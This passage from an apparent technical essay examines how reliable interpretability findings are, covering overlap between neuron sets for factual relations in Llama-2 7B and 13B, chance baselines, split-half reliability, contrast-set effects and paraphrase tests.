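They also tested whether the method favours certain units regardless of grammar, for instance because their activations are unusually large or erratic. They took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half "ungrammatical", and ran the search on two halves of these false pairs. The overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly the figure expected by chance. Each half contained 250 pairs rather than 500, but the smaller sample can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points.

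Neither control accounts for units being concentrated in the same layers. False labels give no systematic preference for particular layers, so the shuffled sets don't reproduce the layer pattern of the real ones. In a separate search of the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that units for subject–verb agreement lie mainly in the final layers and units for ellipsis mainly in the initial layers. If the units for two phenomena all lay in the same quarter of the layers, they would share 4% of their units by chance instead of 1%.

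The 67 phenomena belong to twelve categories that linguists had defined beforehand. The table gives the average overlap between different phenomena for six of them.

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these cats") | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject–verb agreement ("the cats sleep") | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Anaphor agreement ("she saw herself") | 23.10% | 7.78% |
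| Ellipsis | 13.64% | 4.50% |
| Quantifiers | 2.14% | 3.02% |
| Irregular forms | 4.32% | 5.65% |

Overall, phenomena share more units within categories than across them (p = 0.03), but the three kinds of agreement seem to account for this result. Each agreement category also overlapped with the other two by 15% to 23% on average, compared with 6% to 8% for categories that don't involve agreement.

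Phenomena with irregular forms share only 4.32% of their units. Noise in the search can't explain an overlap this low, because in the reliability test every one of the 67 phenomena shares at least 63% of its units with itself. Two phenomena that both involve number agreement between determiners and nouns share 86% of their units. This is about as much as a typical phenomenon shares with itself, so the method barely distinguishes them.

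In the Gemma model, units for agreement in English overlap by 9.99% with those for Russian and by 2.22% with those for Chinese. The Russian sets are less reliable than the Chinese ones, averaging 66% between halves compared with 82%. Lower reliability would tend to reduce the overlap, so it can't explain why Russian overlaps more with English than Chinese does.

A further control suggests that 1% is too low a baseline for these overlaps. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped by 13.33% with the agreement units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues stress that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, which is at least 15.26%, but it is much closer to that figure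 than to 1%. It is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

To check whether the selected units affect the models' judgements, they set the top 1% to zero and tested the models on sentence pairs they had not used in the search. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. When they replaced the activations with an average value instead of zero, the gap was smaller, with accuracy falling by 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones.

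Ablation didn't reduce accuracy most for the phenomena with the most reliable sets. The correlation between reliability and accuracy loss was 0.16 and not statistically significant. A search can therefore find the same units repeatedly without those units being especially important to the model.

The results also depend on the size of the set, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same general pattern when they repeated the analysis with the top 0.5% and 5% of units.

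| Units kept | Overlap with shuffled labels | Loss of accuracy, selected units | Loss of accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.54% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| Top 1% | 1.03% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| Top 5% | 4.99% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

Chance overlap rises in step with set size, so an overlap of 5% is meaningful only for the smaller sets. When the set contains the top 5% of units, disabling it also does hardly more damage than disabling random units.

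Overlap also depends on the amount of data. When they split each phenomenon into five parts of 200 pairs and counted only the units found in all five, the overlap fell to between 21% and 84%. On another benchmark, with just 20 pairs in each half, the units from the two halves overlapped less with each other than with those from the main dataset. Without the split-half figure, a reader could attribute the low overlap to the model, when it mostly reflects a shortage of sentences.

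### How stable are other interpretability results?

Not all such searches are as reliable as the one in the grammar study. Much of the recent evidence concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections identified as responsible for a task. Circuit studies usually compare sets of connections, not neurons, but they also score components on a sample of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones.

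Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested circuits for three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion weights. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original data and allowing repeats. The average Jaccard index between the circuits from these datasets was 0.561. The average was 0.790 with newly generated prompts of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. A bootstrap sample typically omits over a third of the original prompts, which may partly explain why bootstrapping gave the lowest average.

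Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two sets of equal size have an index of 0.8 when they share about 89% of their members. Only about six of the 67 grammar phenomena would reach that level, although separate halves are a harder test than bootstrap samples, which have many prompts in common. The threshold is less suitable for very small sets, because a single member can change the index substantially. Some of the circuits had fewer than ten connections, and two circuits of six connections that differ in just one have a Jaccard index of 0.71. In a set of 3,000 neurons, a single member barely affects the index.

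Part of the instability comes from the scoring method. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Their new method of scoring connections, which follows each activation more closely as the input changes, produced circuits at least as stable as those from the standard method, and often more stable.

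They also found variation that a random split can miss. In GPT-2 small, they compared circuits for individual sentences in a subject–verb agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. If both halves of a dataset contain the same mixture of templates, split-half reliability can be high even though the circuit depends on the wording. The same applies to relation neurons, since many of the relations have only one or two English templates.

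Two other studies apply these reference points to circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found using different analytic choices with random circuits of the same size. Lower scores mean more stability, and the real circuits score 0.2746 while the random ones score 0.4230. This comparison shows that the real circuits carry information, which their score alone would not show. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures split-half overlap for the 100 highest-scoring connections, averaged over ten random splits. In one Gemma model, the circuits for open-ended judging tasks were stable between halves but reproduced almost none of the model's behaviour. The paper therefore treats split-half overlap as a check on the scoring, not as a measure of a circuit's quality.

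### A recipe for an overlap matrix

To make a matrix of relation neurons that others can interpret, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. State what counts as a neuron, how many the model has, and how many each set contains. Publish the raw counts, since readers can calculate every other measure from them.
2. Divide the facts for each relation into two halves, with no subject in both, and run the full search on each. Repeat this for several random splits. Where a relation has more than one template, also try splitting by template.
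3. Put the overlap between halves of the same relation on the diagonal, where most matrices have an uninformative 100%. Fill the other cells with the overlap between a half of one relation and a half of the other.
4. Shuffle the neurons within each layer and matrix type to find the expected overlap for every pair, and allow for the number of pairs when judging significance.
5. Repeat the analysis with smaller and larger sets, and recalculate chance and reliability each time.

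A cell might then read "31%, with 3% expected by chance and reliabilities of 60% and 52%".

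## Which relations share neurons in Llama-2 7B and 13B?

In Llama-2 7B, relations with the same type of subject or the same type of answer share many neurons. In the 13B model, the clearest overlap is among relations about location. Liu and colleagues published the overlap matrices for both models as plain counts, without estimating how much overlap would occur by chance or how reliable the counts are. In the text of their February 2025 preprint, they discuss only some of the 66 pairs of relations and give exact counts for two, both in the 7B model.

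### The 7B matrix

| Pair | Shared neurons (of 3,000) | What the relations have in common |
|---|---|---|
| person_father and person_mother | 2,053 | Both ask for a parent, often of the same celebrities |
| person_occupation and person_sport_position | 297 | Both ask for a person's role |
| company_ceo and company_hq | "extensive" | Both start from a company |
| company_ceo and person_father | "extensive" | Both ask for a person's name |

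The relations person_father and person_mother share 2,053 neurons, and only 947 in each set are missing from the other. More than two thirds of the neurons selected for person_father are therefore not specific to fathers. No neuron can have a perfect AP for both relations. To score 1 for person_father, its output must be higher on every father prompt than on any mother prompt in the contrast set, and for person_mother the reverse must hold. So each shared neuron fails to separate the two relations cleanly in at least one direction, and many probably respond to questions about parents in general.

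The relations person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297 neurons. Liu and colleagues attribute this overlap to the similarity of the two relations, since a sport is roughly also an occupation. The overlap is far above chance, but 2,703 neurons in each set are not in the other. It is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' later description of the relations in the 7B model as generally well separated, with exceptions.

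The company relations have almost no subjects in common, so the neurons they share must respond to something more general than particular companies. Company_ceo and person_father have different types of subject, but both sets could include a neuron that is active whenever the answer should be a person's name, or one that responds to the similar phrasing of the questions.

The counts come from the preprint, but in the abstract of the EMNLP version, Liu and colleagues still make their main claim that both closely related and less related relations can share neurons.

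### The 13B matrix

Liu and colleagues were surprised to find a "very different" overlap pattern in the 13B model, where many relations that involve location share large numbers of neurons. Their list of examples includes company_hq, star_constellation and two entries for landmark_country. One of these is probably a slip for landmark_continent, which they name alongside company_hq and landmark_country in a later analysis of the same model.

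These relations have very different subjects, but their answers are all places, if a constellation counts as one. For example, the model has to name the city where Cadillac has its headquarters (company_hq), the country where Namba Station is (landmark_country), or the constellation that contains the star 50 Persei E (star_constellation). Overlap between these relations therefore can't come from neurons that respond only to companies or only to landmarks.

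The paper reports no such location group for the 7B model. Disabling the landmark_country neurons also strongly harms performance on other location relations in the 13B model but not in the 7B.

It is harder to tell how different the two matrices are overall, because Liu and colleagues give no statistic for their similarity. The four location relations form only six of the 66 pairs, so the group could stand out even if the other 60 pairs kept roughly the same order in both models. A simple statistic would be the correlation between the two models' rankings of all 66 pairs by overlap. This would compare only the patterns of overlap, because a neuron in the 7B model has no counterpart at the same position in the 13B model.

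### Which layers contain the shared neurons?

In both models, the relation neurons lie mostly in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies also extracted vectors with particular functions from the middle layers of language models. The location relations in the 13B model follow this pattern, but so do most other relations, so it can't by itself explain why the location relations overlap more.

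Liu and colleagues don't explain why person_mother in the 13B model is an exception. The model may have answered few person_mother prompts correctly, leaving few for the neuron search. A search with few prompts selects more neurons by chance, and those would be scattered across the layers.

Whatever the reason, having few neurons in the middle layers limits how many person_mother can share with a relation that has many there. As a made-up example, suppose 2,400 of the person_father neurons were in the middle layers but only 900 of the person_mother neurons were. The two sets could then share at most 1,500 neurons, 900 in the middle layers and 600 elsewhere, compared with the 2,053 they share in the 7B model. A change in one relation's set can alter a whole row of the matrix in this way.

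A single matrix for the whole model also hides differences between layers, because each count adds up the neurons shared in every layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) gives separate matrices for several layers, using the 500 most active neurons for each subject area. In layer 5, nearly all subject areas overlap heavily. In layers 15 and 25, similar subject areas share more neurons than dissimilar ones, most clearly in layer 25. By layer 35, overlap has risen again and the groups are less distinct.

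This method selects neurons by activity alone, so some of the overlap probably comes from neurons that are active on almost any text. Still, the change in overlap with depth suggests that layer-by-layer matrices for Llama-2 could help show whether the location relations in the 13B model share neurons throughout the middle layers or only in a few of them.

### Do relations overlap because they share a concept?

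Liu and colleagues suggest that relations share neurons because they share concepts, their term for the types of thing that a relation connects. For example, company_ceo connects the concepts "company" and "CEO", and company_hq also involves "company".

To test this, they grouped the facts in the dataset by type of subject, which gave 11 concepts, including company, person, star and superhero. They then searched for neurons associated with each concept using the same method as for relations, but with new prompts that combined a subject with a general opening, as in "Lincoln has a". The same openings appeared in the positive and contrast prompts, so a neuron had to respond to the subject, rather than to words like "has a", to get a high score.

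They kept the top 3,000 neurons for each concept and counted how many were also in each relation's set. The table lists the overlaps they describe in words.

| Concept | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Location concepts | Mostly with landmark_country | Spread over company_hq, landmark_continent and landmark_country |
| Person | Spread over all the person relations | Little overlap with relations such as person_mother |
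| Company | Not described | Large overlap with company_ceo |

In the 13B model, the location concept "city" overlaps clearly with company_hq, and "landmark" with landmark_continent. This fits the location group in the 13B matrix, because several relations in that model draw on neurons associated with places. In the 7B model, mainly landmark_country draws on such neurons.

However, two relations can each share neurons with a concept without sharing any with each other. If one relation shares *a* neurons with a concept's set of 3,000 and another shares *b*, the two relations must have at least *a* + *b* − 3,000 neurons in common. If each shares 1,000, this minimum is below zero, so they could overlap with entirely different parts of the concept's set. Testing the explanation requires counting the neurons in all three sets, but the published tables compare only one relation with one concept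 at a time.

Such a count would also show how much of the overlap is due to concepts. If company_ceo and company_hq shared 500 neurons and 400 of them were also in the set for "company", the concept would account for most of the overlap. If only 50 were, most of the overlap would have some other cause. Liu and colleagues find that most neurons are in a relation's set or a concept's set but not both, so the second result is plausible.

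The explanation is also very broad. By a count that is not in the preprint, 24 of the 66 pairs share a concept, which is more than a third, although Liu and colleagues treat substantial overlap as the exception. In 15 of the 24, both relations are about people. Another pair is about companies and another about landmarks. The remaining seven pairs have the same type of answer, if cities, countries, continents and constellations all count as places and a CEO's name counts as a person's name.

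A shared concept can therefore explain why two relations might overlap, but not which pairs do in a particular model. The relations company_hq and landmark_country have places as answers in both models, so their meaning alone can't explain why location relations overlap so much in the 13B model and not in the 7B.

### A case that fits and a case that doesn't

The overlap between "company" and company_ceo in the 13B model is good evidence for the concept explanation. The concept prompts don't ask for a chief executive, so a neuron that responds only to the word "CEO" would not be in the set for "company". The shared neurons are more likely to respond to companies themselves.

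The overlap between "city" and company_hq is weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues treat "city" as the concept the answer belongs to, but the company_hq prompts contain the word itself, such as "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of?" A neuron that responds to both city names and the word "city" could be in both sets of neurons without helping the model find the answer.

Six of the twelve relations start from a person, yet in the 13B model the neurons for "person" overlap little with those for relations such as person_mother. Liu and colleagues suggest that "person" is a more general concept than the others.

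Another explanation is that the search for relation neurons tends to exclude neurons that respond to people in general. For person_mother, the contrast set contains prompts from five other relations about people. A neuron that is active on every person's name is also active on those prompts, which lowers its AP. For company_ceo, only one other relation starts from a company, so the AP of a neuron that responds to companies falls much less.

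A simple calculation, also not from the preprint, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose each of the other eleven relations supplies an equal share of the contrast prompts, and a neuron has the same high output on every prompt of one type and a low output on the rest. If *m* of the other relations are of that type, there are 4m/11 contrast prompts with the high output for every positive prompt. The neuron's AP is then about

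1 / (1 + 4m/11)

| The neuron responds to | Other relations of that type (m) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| One relation only | 0 | 1.00 |
| Questions about companies | 1 | 0.73 |
| Questions that ask for a person's name | 2 | 0.58 |
| Questions that ask for a place, including constellations | 3 | 0.48 |
| Questions about people | 5 | 0.35 |
| Every question | 11 | 0.20 |

A neuron that responds perfectly to people scores 0.35 for person_mother, while one that responds equally well to companies scores 0.73 for company_ceo. If person_mother were the only relation about people in the dataset, the same person neuron would score 1. The weak overlap could therefore come from the choice of the twelve relations, even if the model uses general person neurons to answer these questions.

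The location relations in the 13B model share many neurons, even though the table shows that neurons that respond to any question about a place are at a greater disadvantage than those that respond to companies. Real neurons respond less uniformly than this calculation assumes, so a shared neuron might respond more strongly to two or three of these relations than to the fourth.

The set for "person" may not accurately reflect how the model represents people. The dataset treats presidents and superheroes as separate concepts. In the original search, the contrast prompts came from the other relations. If the contrast prompts for "person" similarly came from the other concepts, they would have included presidents, which would have lowered the scores of neurons that respond to all people in this search too.

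Liu and colleagues also tested whether the concept neurons affect the model's answers. They set the 3,000 neurons for each concept to zero and asked 100 questions about subjects of that type, such as "Hilary Hahn plays the instrument of?" Accuracy fell sharply for Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the 13B model, it stayed about the same for "person" and rose for "presidents".

They suggest that knowledge about people may be spread over many more than 3,000 neurons, or that the selected neurons may hold knowledge that the questions didn't test. The answers to the questions about presidents, for instance, were all historical dates. Either way, the 3,000 neurons for "person" are an incomplete sample of the neurons the 13B model uses for people, so their small overlap with person_mother doesn't establish that the two relations are separate in the model.

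The overlap between "person" and the person relations is more widely spread in the 7B model than in the 13B model, although "person" is just as general a concept in both and the same relations supply the contrast prompts. Neither explanation accounts for this difference without a further assumption about how the models' neurons respond.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The EMNLP version of the study by Liu and colleagues still covers only Llama-2, a model family from 2023. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an overlap matrix for these twelve relations in a newer family such as Llama 3, Qwen or Gemma. It is therefore unknown whether the location group in the 13B model is typical of larger models or specific to that one.

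The 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, concludes that the entanglement between relations is structural and does not result from shared subjects.

The closest result from newer model families comes from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which examines Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. It studies negation neurons, which help to change a model's prediction when a prompt contains a word such as "not". The paper compares the top 256 negation neurons for individual relations with a global top 256. Across 72 combinations of benchmark and relation, the overlap averages 21.5%, or about 55 neurons.

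These neurons affect what a model predicts. In Gemma 3 4B, restoring the activity of 256 of them shifted a normalised log-probability gap by 22.0%, compared with −0.3% for matched random neurons.

The average overlap of 21.5% suggests that a model may handle negation with partly different neurons for different relations, but it is a limited measure of sharing. Some combinations had as few as eight pairs of training prompts, so random variation in the search could have lowered the overlap considerably. The overlap is also measured against a global set rather than between relations, so two relations that each share 55 of their 256 neurons with that set could still have none in common with each other.

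## Does the overlap reflect the relations themselves or the way they were tested?

The overlap probably reflects both the relations and the way they were tested. Subjects that appear under two relations explain little of it, except perhaps for person_father and person_mother. Similar wording could explain more, and no published test rules this out. The choice of contrast prompts tends to reduce the measured overlap by hiding neurons that two relations share. Methods that don't count neurons also find components and properties that recur across relations, but none has been applied to the location group in Llama-2 13B.

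### Do the relations share subjects?

If the same people appeared under two relations, a neuron that responds to their names could be in both sets without having anything to do with either relation. Liu and colleagues therefore counted the subjects and objects that each pair of relations shares. Among the search prompts, most pairs share fewer than 11 subjects, if any. The exception is person_father and person_mother, which share many, mostly celebrities. No two relations share many objects. In the held-out prompts, only person_father and person_mother share a subject, and they share just one.

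A few shared names can hardly affect the ranking. Suppose a relation has 200 positive prompts, ten of them about subjects that also appear under another relation, and a neuron responds only to those ten names. The ten prompts rank first and the rest follow in random order. The neuron's AP is then at most about 0.27, compared with 0.20 for a neuron unrelated to the relation. This calculation is not in the preprint.

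Shared subjects also can't explain why the two models' overlap matrices differ, because the entity counts for the 13B model are very similar to those for the 7B.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the celebrities shared by person_father and person_mother may be one reason the two relations have 2,053 neurons in common. A researcher could check this by assigning each celebrity to only one of the two relations and repeating the search. If the count stayed close to 2,053, the shared celebrities would not be the reason.

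*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, by Hirlimann, Gerstner, Yvon and Schütze, concludes that the entanglement between relations is structural, although its abstract gives no figures. The entity counts are consistent with that conclusion. But the conclusion addresses only one of the possible artefacts, shared subjects, and two relations with no subjects in common can still have similar questions.

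Two relations can also have the same type of subject, as company_ceo and company_hq do. A neuron that responds to any company name should count towards the overlap if the question is which components the model reuses, but it is an artefact if the question is whether the model handles "chief executive of" and "headquarters of" in the same way.

### Could the neurons be tracking the wording?

The held-out prompts for a relation have different subjects from the search prompts but use the same templates, so worse performance on them could also come from disabling neurons that respond to the wording. Seven of the twelve relations have a single English template and four have two. The preprint lists two for company_hq, but they are identical.

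The templates matter because each neuron's score is based on its average output over the whole prompt, and most of the prompt is template. In "Namba Station is in the country of? Answer:", six of the eight words are the same for every landmark. A neuron that responds only to the word "country" would have a raised average output on every landmark_country prompt and on almost no others. Its AP would be close to 1, even if it had no part in finding the answer.

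Several relations also have similar templates. All the questions end in "Answer:", so that word can't separate one relation from another, but the words just before it can.

| Words before "Answer:" | Relations |
|---|---|
| "the city of?", "the country of?" and similar | company_hq, landmark_country, landmark_continent, person_plays_instrument, person_pro_sport |
| "named?" | person_father, person_mother, star_constellation |
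| "a?" | person_occupation, person_sport_position |
| "is?" | company_ceo |
| "which company?" | product_company |

In the 7B model, the overlaps that Liu and colleagues single out all have a possible explanation in the wording:

- The questions for person_father and person_mother differ in one word, as in "Ronald Reagan's father is named?" and "Demi Moore's mother is named?"
- Person_occupation and person_sport_position each have a template that ends in "as a?"
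- Company_ceo and company_hq have "The CEO of Panasonic Corporation is?" and "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of?"
- Company_ceo also has the template "Panasonic Corporation's CEO is?", which resembles the question about a father.

In each case the relations are also similar in meaning, so the published counts can't separate the two explanations.

Similar wording explains the location group in the 13B model less well. The questions for company_hq, landmark_country and landmark_continent have similar endings, but the one for star_constellation ends with "is part of the constellation named?", which is closer to the questions about parents. If the endings had created the group, it should also include the questions about instruments and sports, but Liu and colleagues don't mention them. Both models also received the same English templates, so wording can't explain the difference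 between the matrices unless the models respond differently to the same words.

The overlap could also come from similar meanings among the words in the questions. The four location questions contain "city", "country", "continent" and "constellation", which all name kinds of place. A neuron that responds to such nouns could be in all four sets because the nouns appear in the questions, whether or not the neuron later helps to retrieve a place.

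Results in other languages are some evidence that the neurons don't respond only to particular English words. Liu and colleagues translated the templates into five languages with Google Translate and rewrote those that gave poor results. Disabling the neurons found with English prompts lowered accuracy in nearly all the languages. The researchers suggest that the model converts its input into a shared, largely English representation in the middle layers. If so, a neuron that responds to "country" might also respond to the German "Land", so the neurons could still be responding to the meaning of the question's words.

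The same test produced an exception in the 13B model. Disabling the landmark_country neurons reduced accuracy to zero in English but not in German, where the question was "In welchem Land liegt Namba Station? Es liegt in". Liu and colleagues conclude that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way. The English wording could also explain the difference, and this possibility matters here because landmark_country is central to the location group.

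*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a case where wording created an apparent relationship. The paper tracks the neurons associated with programming constructs, such as "for" loops, during a model's training. When a neuron left one construct's set, the researchers checked whether its association with another construct increased at the same step. This initially seemed to happen more often for constructs that share a word, at 1.41, 1.56 and 1.77 times the chance rate in three comparisons.

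The prompts were responsible. To find the neurons for a construct, the researchers compared prompts that contain it with prompts that don't, but some words appeared in only one of the two groups. For example, "range" appeared in the prompts with "for" loops but not in their counterparts, so neurons that respond to "range" were counted as neurons for the loop. When the researchers left out pairs of constructs with this problem, the rates fell to 0.65, 0.79 and 0.86 times chance. Liu and colleagues' prompts have the same weakness, since "country" appears in every landmark_country prompt and hardly ever in the contrast set.

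### What would a paraphrase test show?

In a paraphrase test, a researcher would repeat the search with reworded questions about the same facts. For landmark_country, "Namba Station is in the country of?" could become "Which nation is home to Namba Station?" For company_hq, the new question could be "Where does Cadillac have its head office?" The researcher would then compare the neuron sets from the old and new wordings, both within a relation and between relations.

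| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Two wordings of one relation give sets as similar as two halves of its facts with the same wording | The search depends little on wording |
| Two wordings of one relation give very different sets | Many of the selected neurons track the template |
| Two relations share fewer neurons when their questions are worded differently | Some of their overlap came from the wording |
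| Two unrelated relations share more neurons when their questions are worded alike | Similar wording is enough to create overlap |

The last comparison separates the effect of wording from the effect of meaning. A researcher could use similarly worded questions for person_plays_instrument and star_constellation, and questions with hardly any words in common for company_hq and landmark_country. If company_hq and landmark_country still shared more neurons than the other pair, it would be much harder to attribute the overlap to the templates.

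Paraphrasing the question would not exclude neurons that respond to the idea of a country in it. To exclude them, the prompt could convey the relation through examples instead of naming it, as in "Eiffel Tower: France. Big Ben: England. Namba Station:". The prompts for landmark_country and company_hq would then share no place nouns like "country" or "city", although the example answers would still be places.

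Liu and colleagues' prompts already allow a limited test with the four relations that have two templates. The test would be weak for company_ceo, because both templates contain "CEO", but stronger for person_occupation, where "works as a?" and "By profession" have little in common.

### How does the contrast set hide shared neurons?

A neuron that responds equally to two of twelve equally sized relations has an AP of only about 0.73 for each, because each relation's prompts appear in the other's contrast set. A real neuron may respond to both relations but more strongly to one, which further lowers its AP for the other. The values below assume 200 prompts per relation and do not come from the preprint.

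| The neuron responds to | AP for company_hq | AP for landmark_country |
|---|---|---|
| company_hq only | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Both equally | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Both, but always more to company_hq | 1.00 | 0.52 |

A neuron counts towards the overlap only if it is in the top 3,000 for both relations, so its lower score matters most. This puts shared neurons at a disadvantage, which makes a large overlap stronger evidence of sharing but a small overlap weaker evidence that the model keeps two relations separate.

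The size of the disadvantage depends on the dataset. If a proportion *s* of the contrast prompts are about the other relation, a neuron that responds equally to both relations has an AP of about 1/(1 + 4*s*). This is 0.93 when the other relation supplies 2% of the contrast prompts, but 0.56 when it supplies 20%. Relations with more prompts probably supply more of the contrast prompts, because Liu and colleagues draw these at random from the other relations' prompts. A neuron that a large relation shares with a small one would then have a high AP for the large relation and a low one for the small relation.

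Liu and colleagues redrew the contrast prompts, but this doesn't reveal this effect because each draw comes from the same eleven relations in roughly the same proportions.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) shows how much such a method can affect the results. It searches for units associated with personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness by comparing each trait with the rest, then measures the overlap between the top 10% of units for each trait. For every pair of traits, the Jaccard index is far below the value expected for random sets. The paper interprets this as a sign that most of the units belong to a single trait, but it also suggests looking for units tied to several traits, which this comparison may miss.

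We would expect overlap below chance if units that respond to two traits are excluded from both sets. In Llama-2 7B, however, person_occupation and person_sport_position share far more neurons than chance would produce, even though each is in the contrast set for the other. This may be because each relation supplies only about an eleventh of the contrast prompts, whereas when there are only a few traits, each supplies a much larger share.

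A simple remedy is to leave the two relations out of each other's contrast sets. A neuron that responds equally to both, and to nothing else, would then have an AP of 1 for each. Researchers could compare the new overlap count with the original to see how many shared neurons were missed because of the contrast sets. The new count would also include neurons that respond more broadly, such as to any question about a place, so it would not replace the original.

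### Do set size, signal and category matter?

*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* also finds that relations differ in how many relevant neurons they have, that the results depend on the choice of internal signal, and that product_company combines different kinds of fact. Each of these can change an overlap count.

In Liu and colleagues' ablation tests on the 7B model, disabling 50 neurons lowered accuracy on star_constellation from 80% to 50%, with a similar fall for person_plays_instrument. But on person_occupation, the model still answered about 20% of the questions correctly with 50,000 neurons disabled. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer critical neurons.

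A fixed limit of 3,000 neurons can turn such differences into differences in overlap. For example, two models might each have 2,000 neurons that respond equally to company_hq and landmark_country, plus some neurons specific to each relation. The relation-specific neurons rank higher because they don't respond to the contrast prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to both relations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
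| Neurons that respond to one relation only, for each relation | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| Places left in each set of 3,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Measured overlap | at most 200 | 2,000 |

The overlap is at least ten times as large in model B, although both models have the same number of shared neurons. These numbers are invented, but any comparison that uses a fixed set size could have the same problem. Publishing the AP of the 3,000th neuron for each relation would help, because a low value would show that the set had room for neurons that respond to several relations.

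In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues tested one kind of neuron at a time. Disabling the top 3,000 neurons from the attention matrices alone did not consistently harm the relation they came from, and the same was true of neurons from the down matrix. The researchers attribute the attention result to components that many relations share, and to facts being stored mainly in the feed-forward blocks.

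These experiments compare the effects of ablation, not overlap. But about a sixth of the neurons in the main search come from the down matrix, and these neurons have little specific effect on a relation, so some of the overlap could come from them. Separate overlap matrices for the gate, up and down neurons would show whether it does.

A mixed category such as product_company can lack a strong set of neurons, even though ablation has a substantially stronger effect for the narrower car_company. Suppose cars make up 30% of the product_company prompts, and a neuron responds to every car and nothing else. Its AP is 1 for car_company but only about 0.51 for product_company, because the other 70% of the positive prompts are scattered among the contrast prompts. A neuron that responds equally to all product_company prompts and to one other relation would have an AP of 0.73. For a mixed category,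 the ranking can therefore place a neuron shared by two relations above one that responds perfectly to one kind of product.

In the 13B model, accuracy on product_company hardly fell as Liu and colleagues disabled more neurons, and they suggested instead that the model might have memorised these facts especially well. The car_company result fits the mixed-category explanation better, since strong memorisation alone wouldn't explain why a narrower search has a larger effect.

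The landmark relations may have a similar problem. The preprint illustrates landmark_continent with the river Elbe and landmark_country with a railway station. If the model processes rivers and stations differently, the highest-ranked neurons for "landmarks" may be those that respond to places in general, which would increase the overlap with other location relations.

### What do relation decoders show?

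*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* tests whether a relation decoder, a simple mapping from subject to object, also works for other relations. This test doesn't select neurons, so it avoids the problems of ranking and set size.

For each relation, the decoder has the form

f(s) = Ws + b

where s is the vector for the subject, W is a matrix and b is a vector. The model's final layer then converts the result into a token. The paper measures how often this token is the right one, a score it calls faithfulness. In the cross-evaluation, the researchers apply the decoder for one relation to the subjects of every other relation. A country decoder made with capital cities, for example, may also name the right country for a dish.

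The main experiments use GPT-J, an earlier language model, with 47 relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. Most decoders work best on their own relation, but many also work to some extent on others, and several of these scores exceed 0.7. The decoders that work on each other's relations include those for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a characteristic. These relations have different subjects but require the same property. The paper concludes that the decoders extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and are not specific to single relations.

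Some of the high scores have simpler explanations. The decoder for the first letter of a word also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. The gender relations have few possible answers, so a decoder could score well by always giving the most common one.

The researchers also compressed all 47 decoders into a single smaller model. The original matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096, contain about 788 million numbers in total. Compressed versions with fewer than a million numbers still predicted the objects more accurately than the baselines, which included decoders compressed one by one. This suggests that the relations share a lot of structure.

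The compressed decoders performed less well on subjects that were not in their training data. For 34 of the 47 relations, they did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. On an extended set of 79 relations, chosen to share properties, they averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for such guessing.

These results make it more plausible that the overlap between relations is real, because the decoders work on the subject's representation rather than an average over the words of a question. They are less informative about the location group. A decoder that returns countries can succeed on another relation whose answers are countries, but it would fail on company_hq, where the answer is a city, even if the model used the same components to retrieve both. The gender and country relations are evidence of reuse between relations with the same kind of answer, but not evidence of a general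 mechanism for places.

### What do attention heads show?

In their study of attention heads, Popovič and Färber avoided fixed templates by using ordinary sentences from FewRel, a dataset of text labelled with relations. The model saw a sentence with the two entities blanked out, then had to fill them in. Just before it produced the second entity, they recorded how much each head contributed to the residual stream.

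They ranked these contributions with the method Liu and colleagues use for neurons and kept the top 3,000 for each relation. They then trained a linear probe to choose between five relations, using five examples of each. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the range of accuracies across four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, three from Llama 3 and one from Qwen3.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
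|---|---|
| Contribution of each attention head | 89.7–91.1% |
| The same contributions after passing through the feed-forward block | 88.4–90.9% |
| Feed-forward state, not divided by head | 80.4–86.4% |
| Attention state, not divided by head | 75.1–86.8% |
| Each head's contribution from the last token of the subject only | 64.6–65.3% |

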